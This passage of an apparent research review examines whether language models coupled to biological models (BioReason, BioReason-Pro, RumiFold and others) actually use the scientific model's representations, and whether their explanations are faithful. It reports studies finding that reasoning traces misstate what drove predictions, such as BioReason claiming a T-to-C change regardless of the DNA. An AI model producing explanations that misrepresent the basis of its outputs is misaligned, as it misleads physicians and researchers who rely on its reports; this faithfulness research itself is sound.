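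To measure it, Kamalov took 307 people with complete data and hid every combination of the four costly kinds of data. Across five ways of handling the gaps, the phantom share averaged 12 to 23 percent, and it reached 28 to 45 percent when all four were missing. One method had a share of exactly zero, but only because its substitute value was identical to the Shapley calculation's baseline. With a different baseline, its share was 18 percent.

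Kamalov argues that a faithful attribution would give missing tests no credit, but whether this is right depends on what the attribution is supposed to explain. When a patient has had no PET scan, the prediction model still receives a substitute value, which may raise its output. "The PET input raised the predicted risk" can then be a correct description of the model. If the language model rewrites this as "the patient's PET scan indicates a higher risk", the statement is false.

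### Checking the text claim by claim

Kamalov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three small open language models from the Qwen2.5 family write reports of up to 200 words for a physician. Another language model then split each report into single claims, and a program checked each claim against the data or the prediction model. For example, to check a claim that a PET scan would change the assessment, the program restores the hidden PET result and recalculates the risk. The claim is correct if the risk changes by at least 0.10.

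| Claim in the report | What Kamalov compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A test is missing | The list of hidden tests | The open models acknowledged 48 percent of missing tests, or 88 percent when the prompt named them |
| A finding raises or lowers the risk | The sign of its Shapley value | The open models were right 86 to 88 percent of the time |
| A missing test would, or would not, change the prediction | The recalculated risk | 27 to 41 percent correct before correction |

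If 87 percent of statements about direction are right and errors are independent, a report with six such statements has about a 43 percent chance (0.87⁶) of getting them all right. The language model was given the correct signs, so it introduced these errors while writing. They were more common when phantom attribution was high, which means that measurement errors can also make the narration worse.

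The statements about missing tests are less accurate than a coin toss. The language models had received no measurement of how a missing test would change the prediction, so they had to rely on general knowledge of dementia or guess from the contributions they were given. A PET scan is often informative, but we can't infer from that how much it would change this model's prediction for this patient. EVEE's language model also lacks a measurement of the effect it describes when it writes that a disruption caused a high score.

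Telling the language models which claims were incorrect and why, then having them revise those claims, raised the accuracy of these statements to 69 percent for the open models and 99.9 percent for Claude. The method partly guarantees this improvement, because the program had already calculated the answer and used the same calculation to grade the revised claim. A more serious problem is that the check needs the result of the missing test. That result doesn't exist for a real patient who never had the scan, so a clinic could not use this correction as it stands. The check that Goodfire would need for EVEE is easier in this respect, because Goodfire has both versions of the DNA and can recalculate the score at any time.

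The automatic checker missed most errors of direction, so the 86 to 88 percent figure comes from a language-model judge. Sending claims back for revision did not raise that figure. To calibrate the judge, Kamalov used 50 reports that another language model had annotated and a physician had reviewed. The physician confirmed all 50 without a change, which is reassuring, but someone reviewing finished annotations may overlook errors they would have found by annotating the reports themselves. The study's 51,200 reports describe only 40 people, under many combinations of hidden data, prompts and language models.

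Some of the annotated reports described a test as missing although its result was available, an error that the list of claim types had left out. This happened in 3 percent of reports on complete data when the language models wrote free prose, and never when they filled in a template with fixed fields. A template for EVEE could similarly separate the probe results from the gene's known diseases, and leave the field for the cause of the score empty until someone has measured it.

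Goodfire tested EVEE's text by having a language model grade whole explanations of 154 variants with high-confidence ClinVar entries. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5 for biological accuracy, specificity and coverage of the mechanism, compared with 2.8 for text based only on the variant's basic record. The profile probably improves the biology in the explanations. A stricter comparison would swap in the profile of another variant of the same type in the same gene, to show how much of the improvement depends on having the right measurements.

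However, all three criteria concern the biology, so an explanation could receive 5 out of 5 while misstating what the disease score depends on. The 154 variants are also among the best studied, and a language model's training data may include medical literature about some of them. Variants of uncertain significance, for which a doctor would most want an explanation, usually have no established answer to grade the text against.

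## How is a scientific model connected directly to a language model?

EVEE's language model receives named measurements of Evo 2, so it can use a property of the activations only if somebody has trained a probe for it. A coupled model doesn't need these probes, because it is a language model that receives a scientific model's representations directly, along with a written question, and answers in text. Tsou, Ozery-Flato and colleagues (2025), in *BIOVERSE*, describe the design as an adaptation of systems that answer questions about images.

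A coupled model could in principle describe something that no probe measures, because nobody has to name the properties in advance. But the reader then has no list of measurements to check the text against, and the language model can also draw on what it learned from ordinary text.

### From activations to the prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. Its layers then process these vectors. Any other vector of the same length can replace a token's vector, and coupled models rely on this.

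The connection in *RumiFold* shows the sizes involved. A frozen ESMC model with six billion parameters produces a vector e of 2,560 numbers for each amino acid. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, needs vectors of 4,096 numbers. A trained projector converts one into the other:

h = λ · LN(W · LN(e) + b)

Here W is a learned matrix with about 10.5 million entries, b is a learned offset, and LN (layer normalisation) brings a vector to a standard scale. The constant λ then scales the result to the typical size of Qwen3's own token vectors. A protein of 300 amino acids becomes 300 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 1.2 million numbers in all.

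BioReason, a coupled model for DNA, uses the usual prompt layout. The projected DNA vectors sit between a start marker and an end marker, followed by the question's token vectors (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025, *BIOREASON*). The language model processes the whole sequence in the same way, so every word of its answer can depend on any of the DNA vectors.

An untrained projector produces vectors that mean nothing to the language model. To train it, developers collect questions with reference answers and adjust the projector to make each reference answer more probable:

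objective = sum over i of log P(yᵢ | earlier answer tokens, question, projected vectors)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the reference answer. The scientific model stays frozen, so its own computation doesn't change. Most developers also adjust the language model, usually through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are pairs of narrow matrices added to its frozen layers. In RumiFold, the adapters have about 700 million parameters, more than 60 times as many as the projector. Most of what training changes is therefore in the language model, not in the connection.

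Because of these changes, RumiFold scores 14 to 21 percentage points lower than the original Qwen3-8B on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, even though its training included ordinary conversations.

### How the designs differ

BioReason predicts which disease a DNA variant causes. A frozen genome model, such as Evo 2, encodes the usual sequence and the sequence with the variant. The sequences average about 4,000 letters, and most pairs differ in only one to three letters. The prompt also describes the gene and its molecular pathway in words. The language model, a version of Qwen3, writes a reasoning trace and then names the disease.

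Fallahpour and colleagues built 1,449 examples from KEGG, a database of molecular pathways. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reference traces, which average about 300 words. In one example, BioReason's trace links a changed letter in the gene PFN1 to the motor neuron disease ALS in ten steps, through a faulty protein and poor transport inside nerve cells.

On 290 test variants, the combination of Evo 2 and Qwen3-4B named the correct disease 97.2 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B reached 93.5 percent after fine-tuning with the DNA as plain letters, and a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations alone reached 88.3 percent. Connecting Evo 2 to the language model therefore added about 11 correct answers. The gain was much larger for classifying variants in protein-coding DNA as harmful or harmless, with only the gene and chromosome as context. The combination reached 80.2 percent on this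 task, compared with 49.0 for Qwen3-4B and 70.1 for Evo 2.

Other systems differ mainly in how much of the scientific model's representation reaches the language model. ChatNT answers questions about DNA, Prot2Text-V2 describes a protein's function, and BioVERSE (Tsou and colleagues) covers cells, proteins and small molecules. *Alignment or Integration?* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes OneVocab, which has no separate scientific model.

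| System | Scientific model | Language model | What the language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer | Qwen3 | One vector per DNA token |
| Prot2Text-V2 | ESM-2 | A Llama model | Vectors from ESM-2's last layer |
| ChatNT | Nucleotide Transformer | Vicuna-7B | 64 vectors per DNA sequence |
| BioVERSE | scGPT, ESM-2 or ChemBERTa, among others | Granite-3.3-8B | One vector per cell, protein or molecule |
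| OneVocab | None | Qwen3-1.7B | The DNA itself, in six-letter tokens |

Li and colleagues argue that projectors can blur small but important differences, such as a single changed letter. A linear projector doesn't have to blur them. RumiFold's matrix maps 2,560 numbers to 4,096, so it can preserve nearly every difference between two vectors. ChatNT is more likely to lose detail, because its projector compresses 2,048 DNA tokens into 64 vectors.

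Li and colleagues built their own version of ChatNT on Qwen3-1.7B, and it reached only 46.9 percent accuracy on the KEGG task. They attribute this to the compression. But in Fallahpour and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3 model of the same size reached 85.2 percent with the DNA given as plain letters and no genome model. The detail lost in compression is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and this version may also have been poorly trained.

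BioVERSE compresses further, normally averaging a whole protein into one vector. That vector can convey what kind of protein it is, but a language model would have difficulty recovering from it which cysteine binds the zinc.

In BioVERSE's first training stage, the language model is frozen and only the projector learns. Tsou and colleagues compare two ways of training it. One is the objective above. The other, contrastive training, skips the language model's layers and moves each biological vector closer to a vector for its own description than to vectors for other descriptions. For one protein, the loss is

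loss = −log [exp(s_own ÷ τ) ÷ sum over j of exp(sⱼ ÷ τ)]

where sⱼ is the similarity between the protein's vector and description j, and τ is a learned constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a zinc finger has a similarity of 0.8 to its own description, 0.6 to that of a kinase and 0.2 to that of collagen. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is already low, although the vector may contain nothing about the four residues that hold the zinc. Those would matter only if the batch included descriptions of very similar proteins.

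Freezing the language model helps interpretation, because any new information about the protein has to come through the projected vectors. BioVERSE loses this advantage in its second stage, when Tsou and colleagues train the projector together with adapters in the language model. Prot2Text-V2 also starts with contrastive training, for 12 passes through the data, and then trains for 24 passes on questions and answers. CellWhisperer applies contrastive training to single cells. Tsou and colleagues describe it as aligning Geneformer, a model of gene activity, with the text model BioBERT.

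Several protein systems give the language model more than sequence representations. ProtChatGPT and ProteinGPT, two early examples, added a second encoder for the protein's three-dimensional structure. BioReason-Pro, a 2026 successor to BioReason, combines representations from the protein model ESM3 with text about the organism, the protein's domains and its interaction partners. The prompt also contains a list of functions predicted by a separate model, GO-GPT. With so much text available, the answer may depend little on ESM3's representations. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) examines this possibility.

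DynaReason-Pro, introduced in *Beyond Static Structures* (2026), relies on text even more. It feeds information about the different shapes a protein can take to a module that predicts function terms. The language model then receives those terms along with the sequence and database entries. The shapes influence the explanation only through the predicted terms, so this design is closer to EVEE's two-stage narration than to a direct connection. In *ProtTeX* (2025), the language model generates a protein structure as an intermediate step and then uses it to predict function, so a researcher can check that part of its reasoning against an experimental structure.

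OneVocab extends the language model's vocabulary with six-letter pieces of DNA and trains the whole model on DNA and text together. It reached 99.3 percent on the KEGG task. Li and colleagues compare this with 88.4 percent for BioReason, but that figure is for a smaller version of BioReason without Evo 2. Cell2Sentence-Scale takes a similar approach to cells, writing each one as a list of gene names ordered by activity. Such designs may well be more accurate, but they can't explain Evo 2 or a single-cell model because they don't contain either.

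### What each stage of training does to accuracy

Developers usually train a coupled model in stages. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 100 models to measure what each stage contributes (*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, 2026). They connected small language models to Evo 2 for DNA, TranscriptFormer for gene activity in cells, and ESM3 for proteins. They tested each model on familiar kinds of problems and on new ones, such as those involving pathways, a disease or species absent from training.

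Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce reference traces and answers, helped most on familiar problems. With Qwen3-1.7B on the KEGG task, accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68 percent after one pass through the data to about 90 percent after 16. Accuracy on new pathways peaked at about 73 percent after two to four passes and fell to about 68 percent after 32. In the cell task, accuracy on the new disease fell by roughly 18 percentage points from its peak. Adding more examples was safer than repeating the same ones. When Fesser and colleagues increased the protein examples from 4,000 to 20,000 and trained for a single pass, the smaller model's score on new species doubled from 0.11 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1.

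Reinforcement learning then recovered some of the lost generality. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Accuracy on new pathways rose by about 5 percentage points, and the larger protein model's score on new species rose by about 0.08. With the total fixed at eight passes, Fesser and colleagues got the best results on new problems from one to three passes of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For the smaller DNA model, such a mixture reached about 78 percent accuracy on new pathways, compared with 71 percent for supervised fine-tuning alone. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because each of its passes needs more computation.

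Fallahpour and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on their smallest combination, Nucleotide Transformer with Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy rose from 88.4 to 89.7 percent, about four more correct answers out of 290.

Training the language model on general biology text before teaching it the task may be the stage that matters most for interpretation. Fesser and colleagues did this with some of their language models. With the smaller DNA model, it raised accuracy on new pathways by about 20 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 8 after reinforcement learning. Evo 2 was the same with and without this training, and the biology text contained none of its activations. So a coupled model can become much better at naming the disease because its language model has learned more biology, which makes accuracy a poor guide to how much the model's output reveals about Evo 2.

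Fesser and colleagues scored only the final answers, so, as they note, they can't fully separate genuine biological reasoning from shortcuts that happen to give the right result. It is also unknown whether the traces improved when the answers did.

### What the training rewards

The reference texts for all these systems describe biology rather than what the scientific model computed. BioReason's traces describe how variants cause disease, and Claude wrote them without access to Evo 2's activations. BioVERSE's training texts list the known functions of proteins, describe small molecules, and summarise the type and tissue of cells.

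Suppose someone connects the hypothetical zinc model to a language model and trains the combination on database descriptions of proteins. A zinc finger's description might be "binds zinc through two cysteines and two histidines", whether the zinc model detects those residues or only recognises the protein family. If it only recognises the family, the faithful explanation is "the model recognised the family", but training would make the language model less likely to write that because it doesn't match the description.

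The problem is easier to see when the prediction is wrong. If a mutation removes one of the cysteines, the protein no longer binds zinc, but the zinc model still outputs "binds". Training on an accurate reference text about the protein would then teach the language model to correct the zinc model's mistake instead of explaining it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because the reward for the correct disease doesn't depend on the trace's claims about Evo 2. A reward for the trace's format wouldn't help either.

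Fallahpour and colleagues write that BioReason "articulates its decision-making" in its traces. This claim about how the combined system reaches its answer would need separate evidence. Even if the claim were true, the trace wouldn't explain a prediction by Evo 2, because Evo 2 predicts DNA letters and BioReason uses Evo 2's representations without using any of its predictions.

Common ways of grading the text have the same limitation. Li and colleagues had the language model o3-mini compare each system's traces with reference traces and score them from 0 to 10. OneVocab, which has no scientific model, scored 8.5 for similarity in meaning and 8.9 for logic, while BioReason scored 4.9 and 6.1. These scores therefore can't measure how well a trace describes a scientific model's computation.

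A coupled model can also match many reference texts by recognising that a protein is related to one in its training data. As a baseline for Prot2Text-V2, RumiFold's developers gave each test protein the description of the training protein with the most similar average ESM-2 representation. These copied descriptions scored 42.9 on BLEU-4, which measures phrases shared with the reference text, while Prot2Text-V2's descriptions scored 39.0.

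Coupled models can still provide some evidence about the scientific model. If a language model answers a question correctly with the representations and fails without them, the representations must contain relevant information. The coupled model then works like a probe that answers in words and, like other probes, it doesn't show that the scientific model uses the information. It is also harder to interpret than a linear probe, because the language model may combine a vague clue from the representations, such as the protein family, with detailed facts it learned from text.

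### Training on statements about the model

A better training target would take its correct answers from the scientific model itself. RumiFold's training includes a step of this kind. RumiFold is a language model that first processes ESMC's vectors to predict a protein's structure and then answers questions about that structure. Its developers asked questions such as how far apart two amino acids are or which ones are in contact, and calculated the correct answers from RumiFold's predicted structure rather than the experimental one.

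An early version still answered some questions from ESMC's features without using the predicted structure. The developers therefore made the predicted structure worse for a quarter of the structural questions by adding noise to the input. If two amino acids are 6 ångströms apart in the real protein but 20 apart in the structure predicted from the noisy input, the correct answer is 20. An answer based on general knowledge of the protein would be wrong, so this target distinguishes descriptions of the predicted structure from descriptions of the real protein.

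In an experiment with an earlier version, a language model connected to a folding model gave the correct distance 70 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for one connected only to ESMC. The two were almost equally accurate, at 84 and 83 percent, in identifying whether an amino acid is exposed to water, which can largely be predicted from the surrounding sequence. The difference on distances suggests that the language model can learn to report geometry from a folding model's representations. ESMC's vectors may also contain the distances, but in a form that the language model did not learn to use in the same amount of training.

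These answers describe the predicted structure but not how the model computed it. Training would reward statements about the computation only if the correct answers came from interventions. For the zinc model, a researcher could ablate the feature for the metal site, record whether the predicted probability falls, and train the language model to predict the result from the original activations. The training data could include proteins that the zinc model gets wrong, since the correct answer would depend only on how the model's output changed. Other work, separate from the coupled models described here, trains language models directly on questions about activations.

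The language model would also need access to the relevant parts of the computation. Most coupled models supply the output of one layer, often the last, which contains little information about the steps that produced it. The available information also depends on which layer is used. When RumiFold's developers repeated the copying test with ESMC, choosing the nearest protein by the final layer gave a score of 33.5, while choosing it by layer 76 gave 45.9. When RumiFold answers a question, its text-processing pass has access to vectors from all 36 of RumiFold's layers, computed while it was folding the protein.

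For a structure predictor such as ESMFold, an explanation of folding would also need the pair representation, which has a vector for each pair of amino acids. ProtChatGPT, ProteinGPT, BioReason, BioReason-Pro, Prot2Text-V2, ChatNT and BioVERSE don't use this representation, though the first two encode a finished structure. One obstacle is its size. For a protein of 300 amino acids, putting every pair vector in the prompt would make the input 300 times as long as using one vector per amino acid. A projector could compress the pair vectors, but it might discard the relations between amino acids that the explanation needs.

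A comparison model in RumiFold comes closer to connecting a structure predictor's internals to a language model. The developers gave Qwen3-8B the internal states of the folding trunk of ESMFold2, a newer structure predictor, and trained it to predict protein functions. It scored 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as Qwen3-8B with ESMC's vectors. On proteins less than 50 percent identical to any in the training set, it scored 0.431, while the version with ESMC's vectors scored 0.480. This suggests that folding states are no easier than ESMC's vectors for a language model to use in predicting functions. The experiment does not show whether the model could learn to describe how ESMFold2 folds a protein, because the developers did not train it to do so.

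## Do the connected language models use what the scientific model gives them?

A coupled model usually receives several descriptions of the same molecule. BioReason, for example, receives Evo 2's representations of a stretch of DNA, along with text that names the gene and describes its pathway. If its answer depends only on the text, readers can't learn from it what Evo 2 computed for that DNA, even if the biology is correct. Accuracy doesn't show whether this happens, because the text alone may be enough to answer the question. To find out, a researcher has to change one input at a time and see whether the answer changes.

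Fang, Fesser and colleagues did this in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* They tested BioReason and ChatNT for DNA, BioReason-Pro and Prot2Text-V2 for proteins, and CellWhisperer and Cell2Sentence-Scale for single cells. Cell2Sentence-Scale reads a written gene list instead of a representation from a separate scientific model, so its results are only about how it uses that list.

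BioReason's developers had not released their trained model, so Fang and colleagues used versions trained by Fesser and colleagues. The main version connects a one-billion-parameter Evo 2 to Qwen3-1.7B, so the results don't apply directly to the larger combination that Fallahpour and colleagues tested.

### Shuffled inputs

For the first test of BioReason, Fang and colleagues shuffled the letters of both DNA sequences, ran Evo 2 on the result and left the text unchanged. Shuffling keeps the number of As, Cs, Gs and Ts but destroys everything else, including the variant. BioReason's accuracy on 1,449 questions was 0.847 whether the DNA was real or shuffled. Removing the gene's name from the prompt lowered accuracy far more than shuffling did.

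BioReason-Pro gave a similar result on 14,102 human proteins. Its F-max, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for predicted functions, was 0.855 when ESM3 received the real sequence and 0.856 when it received a shuffled one. On 91 proteins that entered the database after BioReason-Pro's publication, the scores were 0.685 and 0.682.

The other four systems got worse. ChatNT's accuracy at recognising splice donors (sites that mark the start of a stretch cells cut out of the RNA) fell from 0.988 to 0.502 on shuffled sequences. Half of the original test sequences contain such a site, so ChatNT would score 0.5 if it answered "no" to every shuffled sequence. "No" would usually be the right answer for a shuffled sequence, since shuffling destroys the site. The drop therefore shows that ChatNT's answers depend on the DNA, not that ChatNT makes mistakes.

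The text may make the DNA redundant, which could explain BioReason's result. If so, the DNA should matter more when the text is removed. Fang and colleagues removed the pathway, the gene's name and then both, and each time BioReason did about equally well with real and shuffled DNA. However, BioReason always had the full text during training, so it may not have learned to do the task without it.

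Evo 2's representations have some effect on BioReason. Shuffling the DNA changed 101 of the 1,449 answers, and repeating an identical prompt changed none. Of the changed answers, 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong disease to another. For BioReason-Pro, shuffling changed the list of predicted functions for 46.8 percent of proteins, usually only slightly. The score rose for 11.2 percent of proteins and fell for 10.8 percent. Both systems respond to the representation, but the changes help about as often as they hurt, so they are not evidence that either system extracts correct facts from it.

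### Conflicting evidence

Shuffled DNA is unlike any natural sequence, so a language model might not use its representation even if it uses those of natural sequences. The second test avoids this problem by combining natural inputs from different molecules.

Fang and colleagues tested BioReason on pairs of questions that it had answered correctly and whose answers were different diseases. They combined Evo 2's representations from one question with the gene and pathway text from the other. BioReason named the disease that matched the text in 97.9 percent of 1,216 such combinations.

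The more demanding protein test used pairs of proteins from the same organism and family that differ in one function, such as a working enzyme and a relative that has lost its activity. When GO-GPT's written list of predicted functions conflicted with BioReason-Pro's other inputs, BioReason-Pro followed the list 99.7 percent of the time. GO-GPT makes its predictions from the protein's sequence, so BioReason-Pro's answers still depend on the protein, but through GO-GPT's list and hardly at all through ESM3's representation.

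The database may not list a function for a protein simply because nobody has tested for it. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated their test with 53 protein pairs in which an experiment had shown that one protein lacks the function. BioReason-Pro followed the text in 98.1 percent of these conflicts.

| System | What the researchers shuffled | Score before and after | Input followed in conflicts |
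|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | DNA letters | Accuracy 0.847 and 0.847 | Gene and pathway text, 97.9 percent |
| BioReason-Pro | Amino acids given to ESM3 | F-max 0.855 and 0.856 | GO-GPT's list, 99.7 percent |
| ChatNT | DNA letters | Accuracy 0.988 and 0.502 (splice donors) | Not tested, since its prompts contain no text about the sequence |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Amino acids given to ESM-2 | Similarity to the reference text falls by 0.177 (without the protein's name and organism) | ESM-2's representation over the protein's name, 97.0 percent |
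| CellWhisperer | Activity levels among genes | 0.98 and 0.53 (one set of immune cells) | The cell's representation over a gene list, 96.1 percent |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale | Order of the gene list | Accuracy 0.446 and 0.351 | The gene list over a description of another cell type, 93.7 percent |

CellWhisperer's score is how often a cell's own representation makes the correct answer more likely than the representation of a cell of another type does. A representation with no information about the cell type would score about 0.5.

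The conflict test answers the objection about unnatural inputs, but it has a weakness for BioReason. The model is asked which disease a particular version of a named gene contributes to. If the DNA came from a different gene, a geneticist might also answer for the named gene and assume that somebody had attached the wrong sequence. The test shows which input the model follows when the text and the DNA conflict, but a model that follows the text could still use the DNA when the text leaves the answer open.

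### Is there anything in the representations to use?

In 165 of the 1,449 questions, the text does not determine the answer, because identical text occurs with different DNA and different diseases. A system that could interpret Evo 2's representations would have a clear advantage on these questions. Fang and colleagues tested 42 versions of BioReason, and the six trained only by supervised fine-tuning answered roughly 42 to 58 percent of these questions correctly. They did worse than always choosing the most common disease for a given text, which is right 70.8 percent of the time.

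This might be because Evo 2's representations don't distinguish the diseases, which would leave the language model with nothing to use. Fang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the disease from the representations and tested it on DNA it had not seen. The probe reached 0.736, compared with 0.708 for the text-only table, and they conclude that the representations contain relevant information that BioReason underuses.

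For BioReason, this evidence is weak. The difference is about five questions out of 165, and it comes from one gene, PRNP, which is the subject of 98 of the questions. On PRNP, the probe was right 85.5 percent of the time and the table 70.8 percent. These figures imply that the probe was right on only about 56 percent of the questions about the other five genes, compared with about 71 percent for the table.

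The probe may also have been too weak. It used the average of Evo 2's representations over 2,048 positions, which nearly hides the effect of one changed letter. EVEE's probe, which avoids such averaging, separates harmful from harmless variants very well using Evo 2's activations. This makes it more likely that a better probe would find more, though it doesn't show that the disease can be identified from the activations.

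The evidence for ESM3 is somewhat stronger. Fang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish proteins within the same family, so a probe could not succeed by identifying the family alone. The scores below are AUROCs calculated within each family.

| Property | Proteins | Probe on ESM3's output | Probe on the vectors after the projector | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 199 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
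| Delivery to an organelle | 232 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| DNA binding | 109 | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

DNA binding is the only property for which the vectors that reach the language model are clearly more informative than BioReason-Pro's answers. The comparison may also favour the probes, which give graded scores, while BioReason-Pro either lists a function or doesn't. A probe given both GO-GPT's predictions and ESM3's representations outperformed GO-GPT's predictions alone on all three properties. This is better evidence of unused information, since ESM3's representations seem to contain something that the text lacks.

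### Why the text wins

BioReason's main task is easy to solve without DNA. Fang and colleagues built a table that lists, for each gene, the disease most often associated with it in the training questions. The table answered 93.2 percent of the test questions correctly, more than the classifier that Fallahpour and colleagues had trained on Evo 2's representations alone did. During training, a language model can therefore reach high accuracy from the gene's name in the prompt, with little accuracy left to gain by learning what the projected vectors mean.

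The two systems that hardly benefit from their representations always had informative text during training. The other systems were trained differently. ChatNT's questions contain no text about the sequence. CellWhisperer always had a cell's representation during training, and Cell2Sentence-Scale had only the gene list. Prot2Text-V2 receives the protein's name and organism, but training hid each with a probability of 0.8, so both were missing 64 percent of the time.

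Fang and colleagues present this pattern only as an observation, because the six systems also differ in size, data and design. Retraining BioReason with the gene's name hidden in most examples could settle the question. An earlier result suggests that the explanation is right. BioReason gained far more from Evo 2 when classifying variants in protein-coding DNA as harmful or harmless, a task where the text helped little.

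Further training doesn't necessarily make a language model use the representation more. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 0.823 to 0.847, but the number of answers that changed when the DNA was shuffled fell from 229 to 101. Consistent with this, Fan, Ma and colleagues found in *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding* that, for text-based reasoning on proteins, reinforcement learning mainly amplified superficial keyword patterns and added no new biological knowledge.

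Accuracy and use of the input can also rise together, as they do in Cell2Sentence-Scale. Fang and colleagues removed marker genes, which are more active in one cell type than in others, from the gene list. As a control, they removed the same number of other genes with similar activity. The two-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 0.140 without the markers and 0.363 without the control genes. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.127 and 0.446. The larger version is more accurate and depends more on the marker genes, the ones a biologist would examine.

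The gene table also changes how to interpret the accuracy that Fesser and colleagues reported on new pathways, because a model can do well on these by memorizing which disease goes with which gene. Of the 145 held-out questions on new pathways that Fang and colleagues examined, 139 name a gene that also appears in the training questions, and the gene table answered 91.7 percent correctly.

### What the reasoning traces describe

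BioReason's reasoning trace begins with claims about which DNA letter changed, where it is and which gene it is in, and then proceeds from the gene to the disease. The first claim is useful for testing because a reader can check it by comparing the two DNA sequences, without judging any biology.

Fang and colleagues tested BioReason on the 145 held-out questions. After reinforcement learning, it wrote in all 145 traces that a T had changed to a C, and it did the same when they shuffled the DNA. Thirty-four of the variants were not single-letter substitutions, and the claim was right for 7.2 percent of the other 111. T to C is the most common change in the training data, so BioReason had apparently learned the most frequent answer. The version without reinforcement learning varied its claim more but was right only 3.6 percent of the time.

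The traces also give the variant's position on the chromosome, although neither the text nor the DNA windows give it. The later steps may be good biology, but they can't be a report of what Evo 2 detected if they would be the same for any DNA once the prompt has named the gene.

BioReason-Pro's traces have a different fault, which is that they can describe functions that the final answers leave out. In one set of conflicting inputs, the database annotations came from protein B, while GO-GPT's list and ESM3's representation came from protein A. Fang and colleagues selected 53 cases in which B's annotations imply a function that A's inputs don't support. All 53 traces cited B's annotation, and 23 also stated the function in words that the prompt did not supply. None of the 53 final answers included the function. In one case, the trace describes a module that recognises DNA, but the answer lists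 no DNA-binding function.

The prediction matched GO-GPT's list, but a reader of such a trace would think that the annotation had shaped the prediction. The trace and the answer depend on different inputs, so the trace is poor evidence of how BioReason-Pro reached its own prediction, and even weaker evidence of what ESM3 computed.

Cell2Sentence-Scale doesn't normally write a rationale, so Fang and colleagues prompted its larger version to list the genes that supported its cell type prediction. It listed 63 to 68 genes per cell on average. Between 63 and 85 percent of them were genes for ribosomal proteins, which are part of the protein-building machinery in every cell. Only 10.6 percent were markers of the correct type, fewer than the 16.2 percent expected from picking genes at random. Yet the removal experiment had shown that the model's accuracy depends heavily on the markers.

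The first five genes it named were more informative, and 21.6 percent of them were markers. When it chose the wrong cell type, its first five genes included markers of the type it had chosen more often than chance (24.2 percent against 9.9 percent, in the 452 cases where the comparison was possible). This is a good sign, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should support the mistaken answer.

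Asking for a rationale also changed the predictions. With the request added to an otherwise identical prompt, Cell2Sentence-Scale chose a different cell type for 18.2 percent of cells, and its accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.41. The rationales for those cells therefore accompany predictions that the system would not have made without the request.

### Training BioReason to report the change

BioReason's original training included traces that named the changed letters, but the letters were a tiny part of a long text. Fang and colleagues tried to fix this by training new versions to replace the trace with one line giving the position of the change, the old letter and the new one, followed by the disease. The text of the question doesn't contain the letters, so the language model could get them only from Evo 2's representations.

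The repair initially appeared to work. With DNA windows of 257 letters, the new version gave the correct pair of letters for 67.1 percent of the held-out questions. Shuffling the DNA reduced this to 12.2 percent. When the researchers substituted DNA from another question, the model often gave that question's letters instead. By the standards of the shuffling and conflict tests, this version of BioReason uses Evo 2's representations.

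But 135 of the 145 held-out questions contained DNA that had also appeared in the training set with different text. Fang and colleagues therefore combined the held-out and validation questions and separated them by whether the DNA was new:

| | DNA seen in training (218 questions) | New DNA (72 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 257-letter windows | 69.1 percent | 14.8 percent |
| 2,048-letter windows | 60.6 percent | 10.6 percent |
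| Always answering "T to C" | 10.1 percent | 11.1 percent |

On new DNA, the trained versions hardly did better than always giving the same answer. The language model most likely learned to recognise individual stretches of DNA from their representations and recall the change that went with each, instead of learning to find the difference between the two sequences.

The extra training also did little to make the system's disease answers depend on the DNA. In the version with 257-letter windows, shuffling the DNA lowered accuracy on the letters by 0.549 but accuracy on the disease by only 0.021. A system can state a fact about its input correctly and still base the rest of its answer on something else.

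The training set had only 1,159 questions, many of them with the same DNA, so this experiment doesn't show that the task is impossible. A developer could easily make millions of examples by changing letters in random stretches of DNA, and these would be much harder for a model to memorise.

### Copying from the nearest relative

Recognising training examples is a broader problem in this field because most benchmarks reward it. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with a method that finds the training protein most similar to each test protein and copies its description. The scores below are averages of measures of overlap with the reference text, out of 100.

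| Benchmark | Copying from the most similar sequence | Best coupled model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mol-Instructions (four protein tasks) | 66.7 | 63.4 (FAPM) |
| UniProtQA | 88.2 | 62.0 (BioMedGPT) |
| Swiss-Prot and ProteinKG25 | 78.3 | 66.2 (ProtT3) |

Copying also beat the language models that received the sequence as letters, although FAPM was slightly better than copying on two of the four Mol-Instructions tasks. When Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches protein by protein on the function task, they found groups of proteins for which both failed, both succeeded, or only copying succeeded, but no comparable group for which only the language model succeeded.

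The data are part of the reason. Wu and colleagues found that a similar training protein had the same label as the test protein more than 50 percent of the time for most tasks, and more than 95 percent of the time for some. The scoring adds to the problem because much of each reference answer is standard wording. In one example, an answer that correctly named the domain scored only 0.27 out of 1 on a common measure of overlap because it used a different standard sentence.

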